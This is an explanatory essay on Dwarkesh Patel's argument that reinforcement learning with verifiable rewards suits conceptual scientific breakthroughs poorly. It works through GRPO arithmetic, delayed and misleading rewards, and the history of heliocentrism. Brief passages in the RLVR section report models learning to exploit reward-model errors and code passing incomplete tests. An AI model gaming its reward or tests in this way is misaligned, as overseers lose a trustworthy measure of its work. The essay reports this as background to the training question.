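# Dwarkesh Patel's argument that RLVR may be disproportionately bad at science

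## What Patel argues

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts many tasks, and an automatic check, such as an answer key or a software test, scores each attempt. Training then makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), described RLVR as the major new stage added to language model training in 2025. AI has made some of its fastest progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can do much of the checking.

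In May 2026 the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel published a short essay called *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*. He argued that RLVR cannot easily teach an AI to make a large conceptual breakthrough, meaning a new theory or concept that changes how a field describes its subject. He drew on the history of science, in which researchers have often needed decades or centuries to find out whether such a theory was right. A training method that depends on quick scores has little feedback to use in the meantime.

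### Patel, Nielsen and the origin of the essay

Patel hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he interviews AI researchers, scientists, historians and economists at length. He wrote *The Scaling Era*, an oral history of AI from 2019 to 2025, with Gavin Leech, and the interview show Triggerpod introduced him as one of Time magazine's 100 most influential people in AI. He readily admits that he is an outsider to most of the fields he draws on here. Much of the history in the essay comes from books he read for his interviews, including Abraham Pais's biography of Einstein and a book by the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, whose terms Patel uses throughout.

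Patel's argument took shape over about two months. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast feed, he released *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, on 20 March 2026. His written introduction covers most of the later essay in four sentences. It also uses the essay's central term, "verification loop", which means the cycle from proposing an idea to receiving evidence of whether it was right.

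The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Michael Nielsen*, which gave the essay most of its material, followed on 7 April. Nielsen is a physicist who helped found quantum computing and co-wrote its standard textbook. He was also active in the open science movement, which presses researchers to share papers, data and code, and he is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute. Patel began by asking him how people recognise scientific progress, since AI developers now hope to automate it. The essay came out the next month (AI Digest, an aggregator, lists it between the podcast's episodes of 15 and 22 May), and Patel presents it as a write-up of threads from the interview.

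### The view he opposes

Patel attributes the opposing view to "some people", whom he does not name. They argue that science is verifiable, because researchers can test theories by experiment, and that AI already excels at coding and mathematics, where verification is quick, because developers can train on the results. They conclude that AI should excel at science too, and perhaps do better there than in fields such as law or literature, where nobody can run an experiment.

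Patel accepts the claim about coding and mathematics, but objects that the word "verifiable" covers two different situations. A test suite can check a piece of code in seconds and can be run thousands of times a day. An experiment may also settle a scientific question, but for a major theory this may happen long after everyone who proposed it has died.

### The premises

Patel moves between historical stories and does not set out his argument in steps. It seems to need five premises.

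1. RLVR works where a computer can check attempts quickly. Patel shares this with the people he is arguing against, so he spends no time on it in the essay. He gave a reason for it a month later in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the maker of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. A benchmark, which is a standard test with a scoring rule, does not differ in any basic way from a training environment. If nobody can write a benchmark for some ability, then nobody can easily train for it with current methods either.

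2. The evidence that decides between major theories can take decades or centuries to arrive. Patel's main case is the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. Its ancient critics pointed out that the stars should then appear to shift over the year, and astronomers first measured that shift in 1838.

3. Until that evidence arrives, the evidence at hand may favour the theory that scientists later reject. Copernicus's Sun-centred model of 1543 predicted the positions of the planets less accurately than the old Earth-centred one. This is worse for training than mere delay. A late score leaves a model with no signal, whereas a misleading score trains it away from the right answer. A reader commenting on the essay spelled this out: any check built on the data of the time would have marked Copernicus down.

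4. A failed prediction does not show which assumption failed. Astronomers twice found a planet off its calculated path and twice proposed an unseen planet as the cause. In one case they found Neptune, and in the other they went looking for a planet that does not exist. A theory makes predictions only together with further assumptions, about instruments or unseen bodies for example, and a wrong prediction counts against the whole bundle. Patel added in the Nielsen interview that any given experiment is compatible with an infinite number of theories, which is why he thinks the comparison between experiments and software tests breaks down.

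5. Scientists nevertheless chose well, by a judgement that nobody can fully state. Astronomers did not wait until 1838 to put the Sun at the centre. Patel puts their success down to "some mixture of judgment and heuristics", and says that people do not understand this mixture well enough to describe it, let alone turn it into a training signal.

Without the last premise, the argument would imply that slow and misleading evidence should have prevented humans from making these discoveries too. Humans did make them, so something other than decisive tests must have guided their work. To train an AI to do the same work, a developer would have to write down that guidance as a scoring rule and then reward the AI for following it.

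This premise is in some tension with Patel's claim that it is almost impossible to tell in advance which research programmes will be progressive and which will be "regressive". If that is so, it is odd that scientists have done so well at choosing between them. A research programme, in Lakatos's sense, is a series of theories that share a protected core of assumptions. It is progressive if its changes predict new facts that researchers then find, and regressive (Lakatos's word was "degenerating") if its changes only accommodate known failures.

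The two claims are probably about different moments. An astronomer had little reason to prefer Copernicus in 1543 but very good reason by 1687, when Newton explained the planets, the tides and falling bodies with one set of laws. That was still about 150 years before anyone measured the shift of the stars. On this reading, the loop that matters runs from the first proposal to the point where informed people could reasonably make up their minds. This is much shorter than the two thousand years Patel sometimes cites, but still far longer than any training run.

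In some of Patel's examples, "verification" means finding out how valuable an idea is, rather than whether it is true. In the Sanderson interview he discussed Niels Abel and Évariste Galois, two young mathematicians of the early nineteenth century. Abel proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Galois approached the same problem through the symmetries of the solutions, and his approach grew into group theory, which later became important in physics and cryptography. A proof checker could have confirmed a complete version of Abel's proof at once, but it could not have shown that Galois's approach was more valuable. Patel estimates that the verification loop on that question could have been a hundred years long. The problem therefore arises even in mathematics, where checking works best.

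Tao had gone further in March, saying that the fruitfulness of an idea depends on what comes after it and on the culture that takes it up. He gave the example of the decimal system, which everyone has built on even though ten is not a special number. He therefore suggested that reinforcement learning may never work for judging ideas the way it does for more localised problems. If he is right, the score for a new concept comes late, and part of it does not exist when the concept appears, because later researchers create it by choosing what to build on.

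### The two conclusions

Patel's first numbered conclusion is that "you can't easily train an RL loop for big conceptual breakthroughs". He does not say that this is impossible, and he limited the claim further in his conversation with Sanderson on 30 June. He said that developers will probably find ways to train AIs for this kind of work in the relatively near term, that the training would seemingly have to differ from current RLVR, and that AIs will "obviously" manage it at some point. His claim is therefore about one training method as it stood in 2026, and he could hold it while becoming much more optimistic about AI in general. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected superintelligence by 2030, though he still granted that progress in mathematics had favoured the parts that are easy to check over new theories.

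Patel's second conclusion is that a society of AI scientists will need members with their own biases, who hold stubbornly to different research programmes for decades if necessary, because nobody can tell early on which programme will pay off. His examples are Einstein, who insisted that physics should have no arbitrarily privileged frame of reference, and the followers of the chemist William Prout, who maintained for most of a century that atomic weights are whole numbers while careful measurements kept suggesting otherwise. Each of these people may look unreasonable individually, but when scientists commit to different programmes, the community doesn't depend on any one of them succeeding.

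This second conclusion follows from the slowness and ambiguity of scientific evidence. It does not depend on Patel's claims about training, so it would apply equally to human scientists and to AI scientists trained without RLVR.

### A narrower claim than the title

The title refers to science, but the first conclusion covers only large conceptual breakthroughs, which are a small part of what scientists do. When a biologist wants to know the shape of a particular protein, the question has already been posed, and an experiment can answer it within a career and often within months. Patel drew this distinction in the Nielsen interview. He said that where a domain is well understood and people want a local solution, developers can train a model on the data. By contrast, he did not expect general relativity to emerge from training on observations alone. He does not repeat the distinction in the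 essay. One reader objected on this ground, asking what kind of science Patel meant and pointing out that some of the most valuable research is biological, with fairly fast experiments.

"Disproportionately bad" is also a stronger claim than Patel's premises support. His opponents expect AI to be unusually good at science because science is verifiable. If he is right about major theories, they lose that reason, at least for this part of science. But that isn't a reason to expect AI to be unusually bad at it, and the essay doesn't compare science with other work in which feedback is slow, such as diplomacy or running a company. The "might" in the title presumably allows for this.

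A larger gap lies between the first conclusion and any forecast about what AI will do. Even if developers cannot train a model directly on conceptual breakthroughs, RLVR could still produce good theorists if training on other tasks teaches the same skill. Patel's argument needs the premise that other training will not teach it, but he does not state this in the essay. He had expressed related doubts some months earlier in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. There he described companies building separate training environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel, and he wrote that if AI were really close to learning as humans do, this whole approach would be "doomed". Someone who sees models being trained in one skill at a time will naturally doubt that they will develop theoretical insight without being trained for it.

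Still, the premise needs its own argument. Einstein didn't train by making thousands of scored attempts to revise the foundations of physics. Like other physicists, he had learned a great deal from problems with known answers, and he must have acquired whatever judgement he brought to relativity without direct practice at scientific revolutions. If that can happen in people, the lack of a direct training signal doesn't rule it out for machines. It depends on how much carries over from the tasks that RLVR can score, and the history of astronomy doesn't show how much that is.

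### What Nielsen said

The conclusion about training is Patel's, although the essay reads as a summary of a shared discussion. Nielsen agreed with him on several historical points. He thought it "very important and central" to keep different research programmes alive, and said that a scientist who meets an anomaly (an observation that disagrees with the accepted theory) cannot know in advance whether it calls for a new theory or a dull correction.

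When Patel said that experiments could not distinguish Einstein's special relativity from the physicist Hendrik Lorentz's rival interpretation, Nielsen called this a strong statement and described measurements from around 1940 that would have been a massive setback for Lorentz's view. Patel then weakened his claim, saying only that physicists had accepted Einstein's interpretation before experiments showed it to be preferable. Nielsen also disliked the word "process" for what scientists do, because it suggests a procedure fixed in advance, and he pointed out that some of the greatest physicists of the period never accepted Einstein's interpretation. The premise that scientists chose well therefore holds for the community over time, but not for many excellent individual scientists.

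Nielsen's position on AI was more open. He accepted that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was an enormous advance, but argued that most of the credit belongs to the decades of laboratory work and several billion dollars that produced the roughly 180,000 known structures it learned from. He said that AI is relieving one type of bottleneck in science, but that this doesn't mean it will relieve every type. He asked which bottlenecks remain and what the prospects are of getting past them, but left those questions unanswered.

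Patel's own example of a shifting bottleneck came from software. Programmers he knew could think up new designs during the three weeks it took to build a prototype. With AI, the prototype takes three hours, and they now run short of good ideas for what to build next, with no quick test of whether a design is interesting.

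## How RLVR works and which tasks suit it

Patel's first premise is that RLVR works where a computer can check attempts quickly. The arithmetic of a single training step shows why, and how slow, absent or wrong checks affect a model. Most published work uses some form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the algorithm. By July 2026 it had become "a dominant paradigm for RLVR", according to *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026).

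### One training step

Suppose the task is a mathematics problem whose answer the developer already knows. The model attempts it several times from scratch, and researchers call each complete attempt a rollout. The model picks each token (a word or a piece of one) partly at random, so the rollouts differ. One may factorise an equation, while another makes a substitution and goes wrong halfway. A program called the verifier then compares each final answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

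A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy problem nearly every rollout earns it. GRPO therefore compares each rollout with the rest of its group and computes a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight rollouts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the two passing rollouts slightly more probable and the tokens in the other six slightly less probable. To keep the change small, the algorithm gives no further credit once a token's probability has moved past a set ratio of its old value, and it applies a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy.

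Rare successes count for more than common ones. If a fraction p of the group passes, each passing rollout gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). In a group of eight, a single pass gets +2.65, while each of seven passes gets +0.38.

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero and the formula gives 0/0. Some implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) describes. Others add a small constant to the denominator, as in *F-GRPO* (2026), which also makes the advantage zero. The model learns nothing from the eight attempts, and the same is true if all eight pass.

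GRPO can only strengthen something the model already does some of the time. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, only about one in 600 groups of 16 rollouts will contain a success, and a developer would need about 7,000 rollouts for an even chance of seeing one. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that saved versions of a model tended to perform worse when they failed every rollout on a larger share of problems (correlation r = −0.86). Weaker models fail more problems anyway, so this correlation can't show how much of the poor performance came from wasted attempts.

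Developers avoid this problem by controlling task difficulty. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer, a filter used in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025). *Envs-FORGE* (2026) rewrites the tasks instead. It took a command-line programming task that the model passed about 75% of the time and made it harder, aiming for a pass rate near 50%, and it simplified tasks that no rollout had solved. This works well for programming exercises, which come in easier versions, but it is much less clear what an easier version of a scientific revolution would be.

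GRPO also assigns credit crudely, giving every token in a rollout the same advantage. If one wrong step in ten makes an attempt fail, all ten steps are penalised. *Learning from Failures* (2026) criticises GRPO for penalising all failures in a group alike, however close they came to succeeding. (GRPO also does not reward variety among correct answers, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out.) The method still works because sound steps turn up more often in passing rollouts than in failing ones, and the errors roughly cancel over many attempts. This is one reason RLVR needs so many attempts, which makes the speed and cost of each one important.

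### From a mathematics method to standard practice

*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question and raised a small model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. It graded the answers with a reward model, a second network trained to predict how good an answer is, rather than with an automatic check. In November 2024, *Tulu 3*, which presented a family of openly released models, introduced "Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards" as a new final stage of training.

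*DeepSeek-R1* made the method widely known in January 2025. DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on human-written solutions. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a set format so that a rule could check it. For programming problems, the system ran the model's code against prepared test cases. The run lasted 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of more than five million scored attempts. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked and revised its own work, although the reward covered only the final answer and the format.

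By 2026 developers were using the same arithmetic to train agents, which are models that act through tools over many turns. For an agent, a rollout is the whole sequence of commands and results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding. It then trained a single model to match the specialists' outputs on its own attempts. One of its clusters manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, each an isolated environment in which an agent can run code. *MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026), from another developer, says further progress needs both capable models and environments that combine "meaningful tasks with reliable verifiers." Developers also use learned judges where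 no rule can score the output.

### Missing, late and misleading rewards

The word "unverifiable" can cover several different problems, and they affect training in different ways.

A model gets no reward, and so learns nothing from a task, when nobody can write a verifier for it or when every attempt fails. More computing power may help in the second case, because a larger group of attempts is more likely to include a success, but it does not help when there is no verifier. For tasks without a verifier, DeepSeek relied on examples written or labelled by people and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

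A late reward still carries information, but waiting for it takes time and limits how many attempts a developer can run. It also makes credit harder to assign, because the model makes more decisions before it gets a score. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) attributes unstable training on long tasks to rewards that are both sparse and hard to verify.

A misleading reward, such as one that would have given Copernicus's theory a low score, does the most harm because the training itself still works. Suppose eight rollouts each propose a theory, and the two with the better theory fail because it fits today's data worse. The other six pass, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is again 0.433. Each of the six gets +0.58, and each of the two gets −1.73. The better theory therefore gets the strongest push in the group, and that push makes it less likely. A longer run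 or a larger group would make this worse.

Developers already encounter milder forms of this. DeepSeek found that long training against a reward model can teach a model to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning. *Autonomous Research Agents* gives the example of an agent that earns its reward by confidently retrieving a fact that is no longer true, because it is scored against outdated information.

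Delay can also distort what training rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) describes training in which many copies of an agent write and run programs at the same time. Programs that finish quickly return more results, while slow ones often hit a time limit, so training favours quick programs whether or not they are better. The running time of the agent's programs fell drastically during training, though some of that may have been a real gain in efficiency. A research agent trained this way could easily learn to prefer ideas that are quick to test, which would be a problem if the important ideas take longer to test.

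### How much delay training can absorb

A delayed reward does not by itself prevent reinforcement learning from working, though Patel's stories of theories that waited centuries for confirmation can suggest otherwise. A game of Go can last hundreds of moves and the rules award nothing until the end, yet AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play better than any human from the results of games against itself. R1-Zero's rollouts could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to twice that, with a score only at the end. Rewards that come after thousands of steps are therefore ordinary. Success depends more on how long an episode takes, how many episodes a developer can run, and whether anything can estimate progress along the way.

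During training, R1-Zero generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and used each batch for 16 updates, so its 10,400 updates required about 650 rounds, one after another. If each round had waited a day for its scores, the waiting would have added nearly two years. At a year per round, it would have added 650 years. Running more rollouts in parallel doesn't remove these waits, because each round must start from a model that has learned from earlier ones. If each experiment took ten years, a model would wait ten years for its first update even if a million experiments ran at once.

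Even a few minutes per execution can be too long for RLVR. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that build and train other machine learning models. A unit test (a short program that checks a piece of code) runs in seconds, but one execution in machine learning engineering took nearly 200 seconds on average. The total execution time for each training example grows with the number of rollouts, the number of steps in each rollout and the time per step, so eight rollouts of 20 steps at 200 seconds per step require almost nine hours of execution.

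The researchers, who work at Meta, traced most of the wait to the size of the datasets. They had AI agents invent new tasks, each with only 50 to 200 data points and a hidden rule that determined the right answers. This cut the average execution time to under 15 seconds and made the training practical. On a benchmark drawn from real data science competitions, the trained models won medals 20% to 67% more often, in relative terms, than models trained only to imitate examples. The result supports Patel's emphasis on quick checks, but it also shows that developers can sometimes shorten a slow loop. That worked here because a small dataset posed much the same kind of problem as a large one, whereas a biologist can't make cells grow 13 times faster.

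The delay that developers can tolerate has also grown quickly. In January 2025 DeepSeek wrote that it had not used large-scale reinforcement learning much in software engineering because evaluation was slow, and that R1 had improved little there as a result. In October 2026 *Li²SAO* (2026) described training on coding tasks with rollouts of up to 300 turns and an hour each. Much of the change comes from asynchronous training, in which the model keeps learning from finished rollouts while slower ones are still running. *MOLT* (2026) reports that this made training 2.4 times faster. But a slow rollout comes from an older version of the model, so its score describes behaviour that the current version may have dropped. This error is manageable when the delay is an hour, but a score that took ten years to arrive would describe a model that was no longer in use.

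Another remedy is to use a value function, a model that predicts the final reward of an unfinished attempt. If a chess move lowers the predicted chance of winning from 60% to 30%, training can penalise that move without waiting for checkmate. Proximal policy optimisation, the older algorithm that GRPO is based on, trains a value function alongside the language model. DeepSeek dropped the value function because it is usually about as large as the language model and is hard to train when only the last token receives a score. Reasoning can also start badly and recover, so a prediction made halfway through may be of little use. Whether to use a value function isn't settled, though, and *Li²SAO* combines a value-based method with GRPO's comparison between rollouts.

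A process reward scores each step of an attempt instead of only its result. In the version in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. If three steps have normalised scores of +1, +0.5 and −1, their tokens get advantages of +0.5, −0.5 and −1. The final step, which contains the mistake, gets the lowest advantage, while the good opening keeps some credit. Zhou and colleagues similarly gave an agent partial credit for reaching milestones. Their system ran several standard methods on each task, from simple to complex, and used each method's score as a milestone.

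These remedies help most in fields where many attempts have already finished. A value function has to learn from finished attempts. A chess program can finish millions of games, but far fewer major scientific theories have been clearly confirmed or rejected, so a value function for science has much less to learn from. Process rewards require a person or model that can identify good steps, which is close to the judgement that Patel says nobody can write down. DeepSeek used no learned scorers of this sort in R1-Zero because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training.

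### What else a task needs

In a November 2025 post called *Verifiability*, Karpathy described verifiability as a measure of how far an AI can "practice" something. It requires an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (the model can make many attempts), and rewardable (an automatic process can score any attempt).

The AI researcher Jason Wei had proposed a longer list in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*: agreement on what counts as a good solution, a check that takes seconds, the ability to check many solutions at once, a score that closely tracks quality, and a way to rank solutions. His "verifier's law" holds that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Wei does not assume that this covers science as a whole. For example, anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it on a population would take years. He also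 points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a good set of tests.

Patel took up the other two conditions in a June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He argues that "grindability" matters just as much as verifiability. By this he means that a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way each time and can be replayed. This is easy in coding, because a thousand agents can each get an identical copy of a software project with the same feature missing.

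His contrasting example is computer use, in which an AI operates websites and applications as a person would. Success is usually easy to check, for example by seeing whether an item was ordered, yet Patel observes that progress has been much slower than in coding and mathematics. A thousand agents can't practise the same purchase on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of popular sites, but he says this currently takes a lot of work.

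The example fits his argument but doesn't isolate the cause. Patel mentions that models see less high-quality visual material in their early training, and that an hour of video takes about a million tokens. Copies of websites already exist. HackerNoon's *Can Your AI Actually Use a Computer* lists a set of 112 tasks, with reward functions, on replicas of sites such as Amazon and DoorDash. The obstacle is therefore the cost and quality of the copies, and Patel expects computer use to improve a lot once AIs can build faithful ones themselves. That improvement would be better evidence for grindability than the slow progress so far.

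Karpathy's terms "resettable" and "efficient" already cover much of grindability. Patel's more useful addition is that every attempt must start from the same place. GRPO scores a rollout by comparing it with others on the same task. If eight agents each start a company in a different city and a different year, the two that succeed may just have been lucky, and the advantage would reward their luck along with their decisions. Patel says the same problem affects winning a court case, trading profitably and helping a candidate win an election. Each attempt changes the world in ways nobody can undo, and the result may take months or years.

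Patel argues that models need all this repetition because they learn far less than people do from each training example. If that changed, a handful of real attempts might be enough. The essay discusses one possible way to achieve this, on-policy self-distillation, in which the model learns to predict what a copy of itself would have predicted after a long working session. This needs no external check, but the copy must have learned the right things. Patel thinks that developers without such a method are betting that practice on tasks they can simulate will carry over to tasks they can't, and he doubts that it will.

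Resets can be slow even in software. *RollArt* (2025) measured training on coding tasks and found that, in rounds where the environment timed out, resetting it took 78% of the rollout time. Someone also has to decide that a task is worth building an environment for. In remarks quoted in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy says that a model's abilities depend on what the laboratories "happen to put into the mix". A model may therefore be weak in some area of science only because nobody has built the training environment yet.

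### A unit test, a laboratory experiment and a theory of gravity

Unit tests meet nearly every condition, since they are quick and a developer can run them on thousands of identical copies at once. Their main weakness is that a program can pass incomplete tests without doing what the user wanted. Developers can reduce this risk by writing more tests.

It is harder to say how well laboratory experiments suit RLVR. Suppose a model designs proteins and a laboratory measures whether each one binds to its target. The measurement is a valid reward, at least for binding. Each attempt can start with a fresh sample, and the laboratory can test many designs in parallel. But each test costs money and materials, repeated measurements differ somewhat, and the results may take a week. If each round took that long, R1-Zero's 650 rounds would take more than twelve years. Developers would have to make the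 model learn more from fewer rounds, or train it mostly against a program that predicts the laboratory's results and use real experiments to correct that program. DeepSeek suggested that future systems might use biological or chemical reagents to check answers in the real world. The algorithm allows this, so for much experimental science the problem is cost and speed.

A model can write a thousand candidate theories of gravity in parallel and reset as often as needed. Some of the checking is quick too. In his May essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel notes that Newton could test his law against the Moon's orbit by calculation. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the ground is, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at about 1/3,600 the rate of a falling apple. It does, and a verifier could confirm the match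 in a fraction of a second.

RLVR can't distinguish between theories that all pass the verifier. Before 1915, a verifier could have checked whether each theory explained a small anomalous drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity explains the drift, but Newton's theory would too if combined with the unseen planet that astronomers proposed. Both theories would get a reward of 1 and the same advantage, so training would not favor general relativity. A developer could add a penalty for inventing unseen planets, but that would also have penalized the correct prediction of Neptune.

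## The long test of heliocentrism

Patel's main example is the theory that the Earth circles the Sun. He says the Athenians rejected Aristarchus's version because nobody saw the stars shift over the year. The model Copernicus published in 1543 was less accurate than the Earth-centred system of Ptolemy, an astronomer of the second century AD, and no simpler. It did explain why the planets sometimes appear to move backwards, and Patel adds that it predicted the phases of Venus, which Galileo saw in 1610. But the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had by then proposed a compromise that accounted for both, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth. Patel says that anyone who insisted on a decisive test could not have known Brahe was wrong until 1838, when the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel measured a star's yearly shift.

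Historians of astronomy would accept much of this outline, but the claim about accuracy is doubtful. That claim matters most for training because it suggests that rewarding accurate predictions would have favored the wrong theory.

### Aristarchus and the missing shift

The essay dates Aristarchus to the second century BC, as Patel does in his interview with Nielsen. The introduction on the interview's Dwarkesh Podcast page gives the third century, which is correct according to *The case of early Copernicanism* (2023), by the philosopher of science Vincenzo Crupi, and a 2008 letter in Physics Today.

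The claim that Athenians rejected Aristarchus's theory because the stars didn't appear to shift is also a problem, since no surviving text shows this. Aristarchus came from Samos, an island off the coast of modern Turkey. Aristotle, who taught in Athens, had argued that a moving Earth would make the stars appear to shift, but he died before Aristarchus was born. The Stoic philosopher Cleanthes is said to have accused Aristarchus of impiety, but Crupi cites two historians who attribute even that story to a philological accident.

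Almost no astronomical writing survives from the century after Aristarchus, so it is hard to say whether his theory failed to spread at first, or why. The historian Lucio Russo argues that later Greek astronomers adopted and developed it. Crupi favours this view but concedes that it is far from the mainstream. Very little evidence therefore survives from the start of Patel's "2,000-year verification loop", and for most of that time there is no sign that anyone tried to measure the shift.

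Astronomers call the shift annual parallax. A finger held at arm's length jumps against the background when you look at it with one eye and then the other, and a nearby star should do the same when the Earth moves from one side of its orbit to the other. The further away the star, the smaller the shift. By convention, the parallax is half of the full yearly movement, and it gives the distance directly:

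distance (in Earth–Sun distances) = 206,265 / parallax (in arcseconds)

Bessel measured a parallax of about 0.31 arcseconds for the star 61 Cygni, which puts it roughly 660,000 times as far away as the Sun. Brahe's instruments, the best of the sixteenth century, could fix a star's position to about one arcminute, or 60 arcseconds. Even the star's full yearly movement, twice the parallax, was almost 100 times too small for him to see.

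Copernicus correctly explained in 1543 that the stars are too far away for the shift to be visible. Ptolemy had reasoned similarly, according to Scientific American's *The Case against Copernicus*. He noticed that the stars look the same as they rise and set, even though the observer's position relative to them changes, and inferred that the Earth is a point compared with their distance. Copernicus had to make the same claim about the Earth's whole orbit. Nobody could confirm this without much better instruments, so the wait for Bessel is a real example of delayed confirmation.

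### Epicycles and equants

Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars. About every 26 months it slows, stops, moves westward for roughly ten weeks and then resumes its eastward course. This is called retrograde motion, and all the planets show it.

Ptolemy explained Mars's apparent reversals with epicycles. In his system a planet moves round a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves round a larger circle about the Earth. On the inner side of the epicycle, the planet moves backwards faster than the epicycle's centre moves forwards, so from the Earth it appears to reverse. Copernicus argued that Mars appears to reverse because the Earth moves faster and overtakes it, much as a slow car seems to slide backwards when you pass it on a motorway.

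Both men had to deal with a second irregularity. Planets really do speed up and slow down because, as Johannes Kepler later discovered, their orbits are ellipses and they move faster when closer to the Sun. Ptolemy placed the Earth slightly to one side of the centre of the large circle, and a point called the equant at the same distance on the opposite side. The epicycle's centre covers equal angles in equal times as seen from the equant, so it moves faster on the side nearer the Earth. This is a very good approximation to an ellipse for a model built from circles.

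Copernicus disliked the equant because it made the motion non-uniform about the circle's own centre. He replaced it with extra small circles, and Patel is right that this made his model more complicated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Nicolaus Copernicus*, Copernicus and his contemporaries thought he had got rid of the equant, but the astronomer Michael Maestlin found it hidden in his models at the end of the sixteenth century. The historian Noel Swerdlow, quoted in another version of these notes, goes further and says the equant was as fundamental to Copernicus's planetary theory as to Ptolemy's.

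This complication was unrelated to putting the Sun at the centre. Swerdlow and the historian Otto Neugebauer point out that Copernicus's model of the Moon is identical to one by Ibn al-Shatir, a fourteenth-century astronomer in Damascus who removed equants but kept the Earth at the centre. Copernicus could also have moved the Earth and kept the equant. Kepler later brought the equant back, and it helped him find his first two laws.

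In *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975), the astronomer and historian Owen Gingerich counted 18 circles in Copernicus's system and 15 in Ptolemy's for motion along the ecliptic, the Sun's yearly path through the stars. This supports Patel against the mathematician Terence Tao, who told him in their March interview that Copernicus's theory was a lot simpler. But Gingerich also calls the theory a profound simplification in another sense, because the observations fix the relative sizes of all its orbits, whereas an astronomer using Ptolemy's system can enlarge or shrink each planet's circles without affecting the others.

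Patel and Tao both say that Ptolemy's system had become accurate through centuries of added corrections. Gingerich found no trace of such corrections. He recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, the standard planetary tables of the late Middle Ages, and showed that they used Ptolemy's original design, with a single epicycle for each outer planet. He used the tables to calculate daily planetary positions over a three-century span, and the results closely matched those published by the leading almanac-maker of the early 1500s. In an article on Counterbalance, he calls the story of the accumulating epicycles "complete nonsense".

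### Why Brahe's system was so hard to rule out

Brahe's compromise has exactly the same geometry as Copernicus's system. If P and E are the positions of a planet and the Earth relative to the Sun, then in Copernicus's system an observer on the Earth sees the planet in the direction P − E. In Brahe's system, the Earth is at rest at the origin and the Sun is at −E. The planet circles the Sun, so its position is −E + P, and the observer sees it in the same direction.

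The two systems therefore predict the same direction, distance and sunlit part of every planet at every moment, if they use the same orbits. Observations of the planets alone cannot show which system is right. Observations of the stars can distinguish the systems, because only a moving Earth makes the stars appear to shift over the year. A physical theory that explains what moves and why can also distinguish them.

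The phases of Venus fit this pattern. In Ptolemy's system Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun, so we should mostly see its dark side and never anything close to a full disc. If Venus orbits the Sun, it should look small and nearly full on the far side of the Sun and grow into a large crescent as it comes nearer to us. Galileo saw the full sequence through his telescope, starting in 1610. This ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement but, as Patel says, not Brahe's.

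Copernicus seems never to have predicted the phases of Venus himself, though his theory implies them if Venus shines by reflected sunlight. In *De revolutionibus* (1543), he mentions phases as part of an old dispute over whether Venus lies nearer to us than the Sun does, and he allows that planets might shine with their own light or be saturated with sunlight. Others later worked out what his theory implied about the phases and tested it.

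| | Ptolemy | Copernicus | Brahe |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | Earth | Sun | Earth |
| Largest errors for Mars | About 5° | About 5° | Same as Copernicus, given the same orbits |
| Circles for motion along the ecliptic (Gingerich's count) | 15 | 18 | No separate count; Copernicus's circles would serve |
| Retrograde motion | An epicycle for each planet, timed to match the Sun | The Earth and the planet pass each other | Follows from the Sun's yearly circle |
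| Venus | Never close to full | Full range of phases | Full range of phases |
| Yearly shift of the stars | None | Required, but possibly tiny | None |

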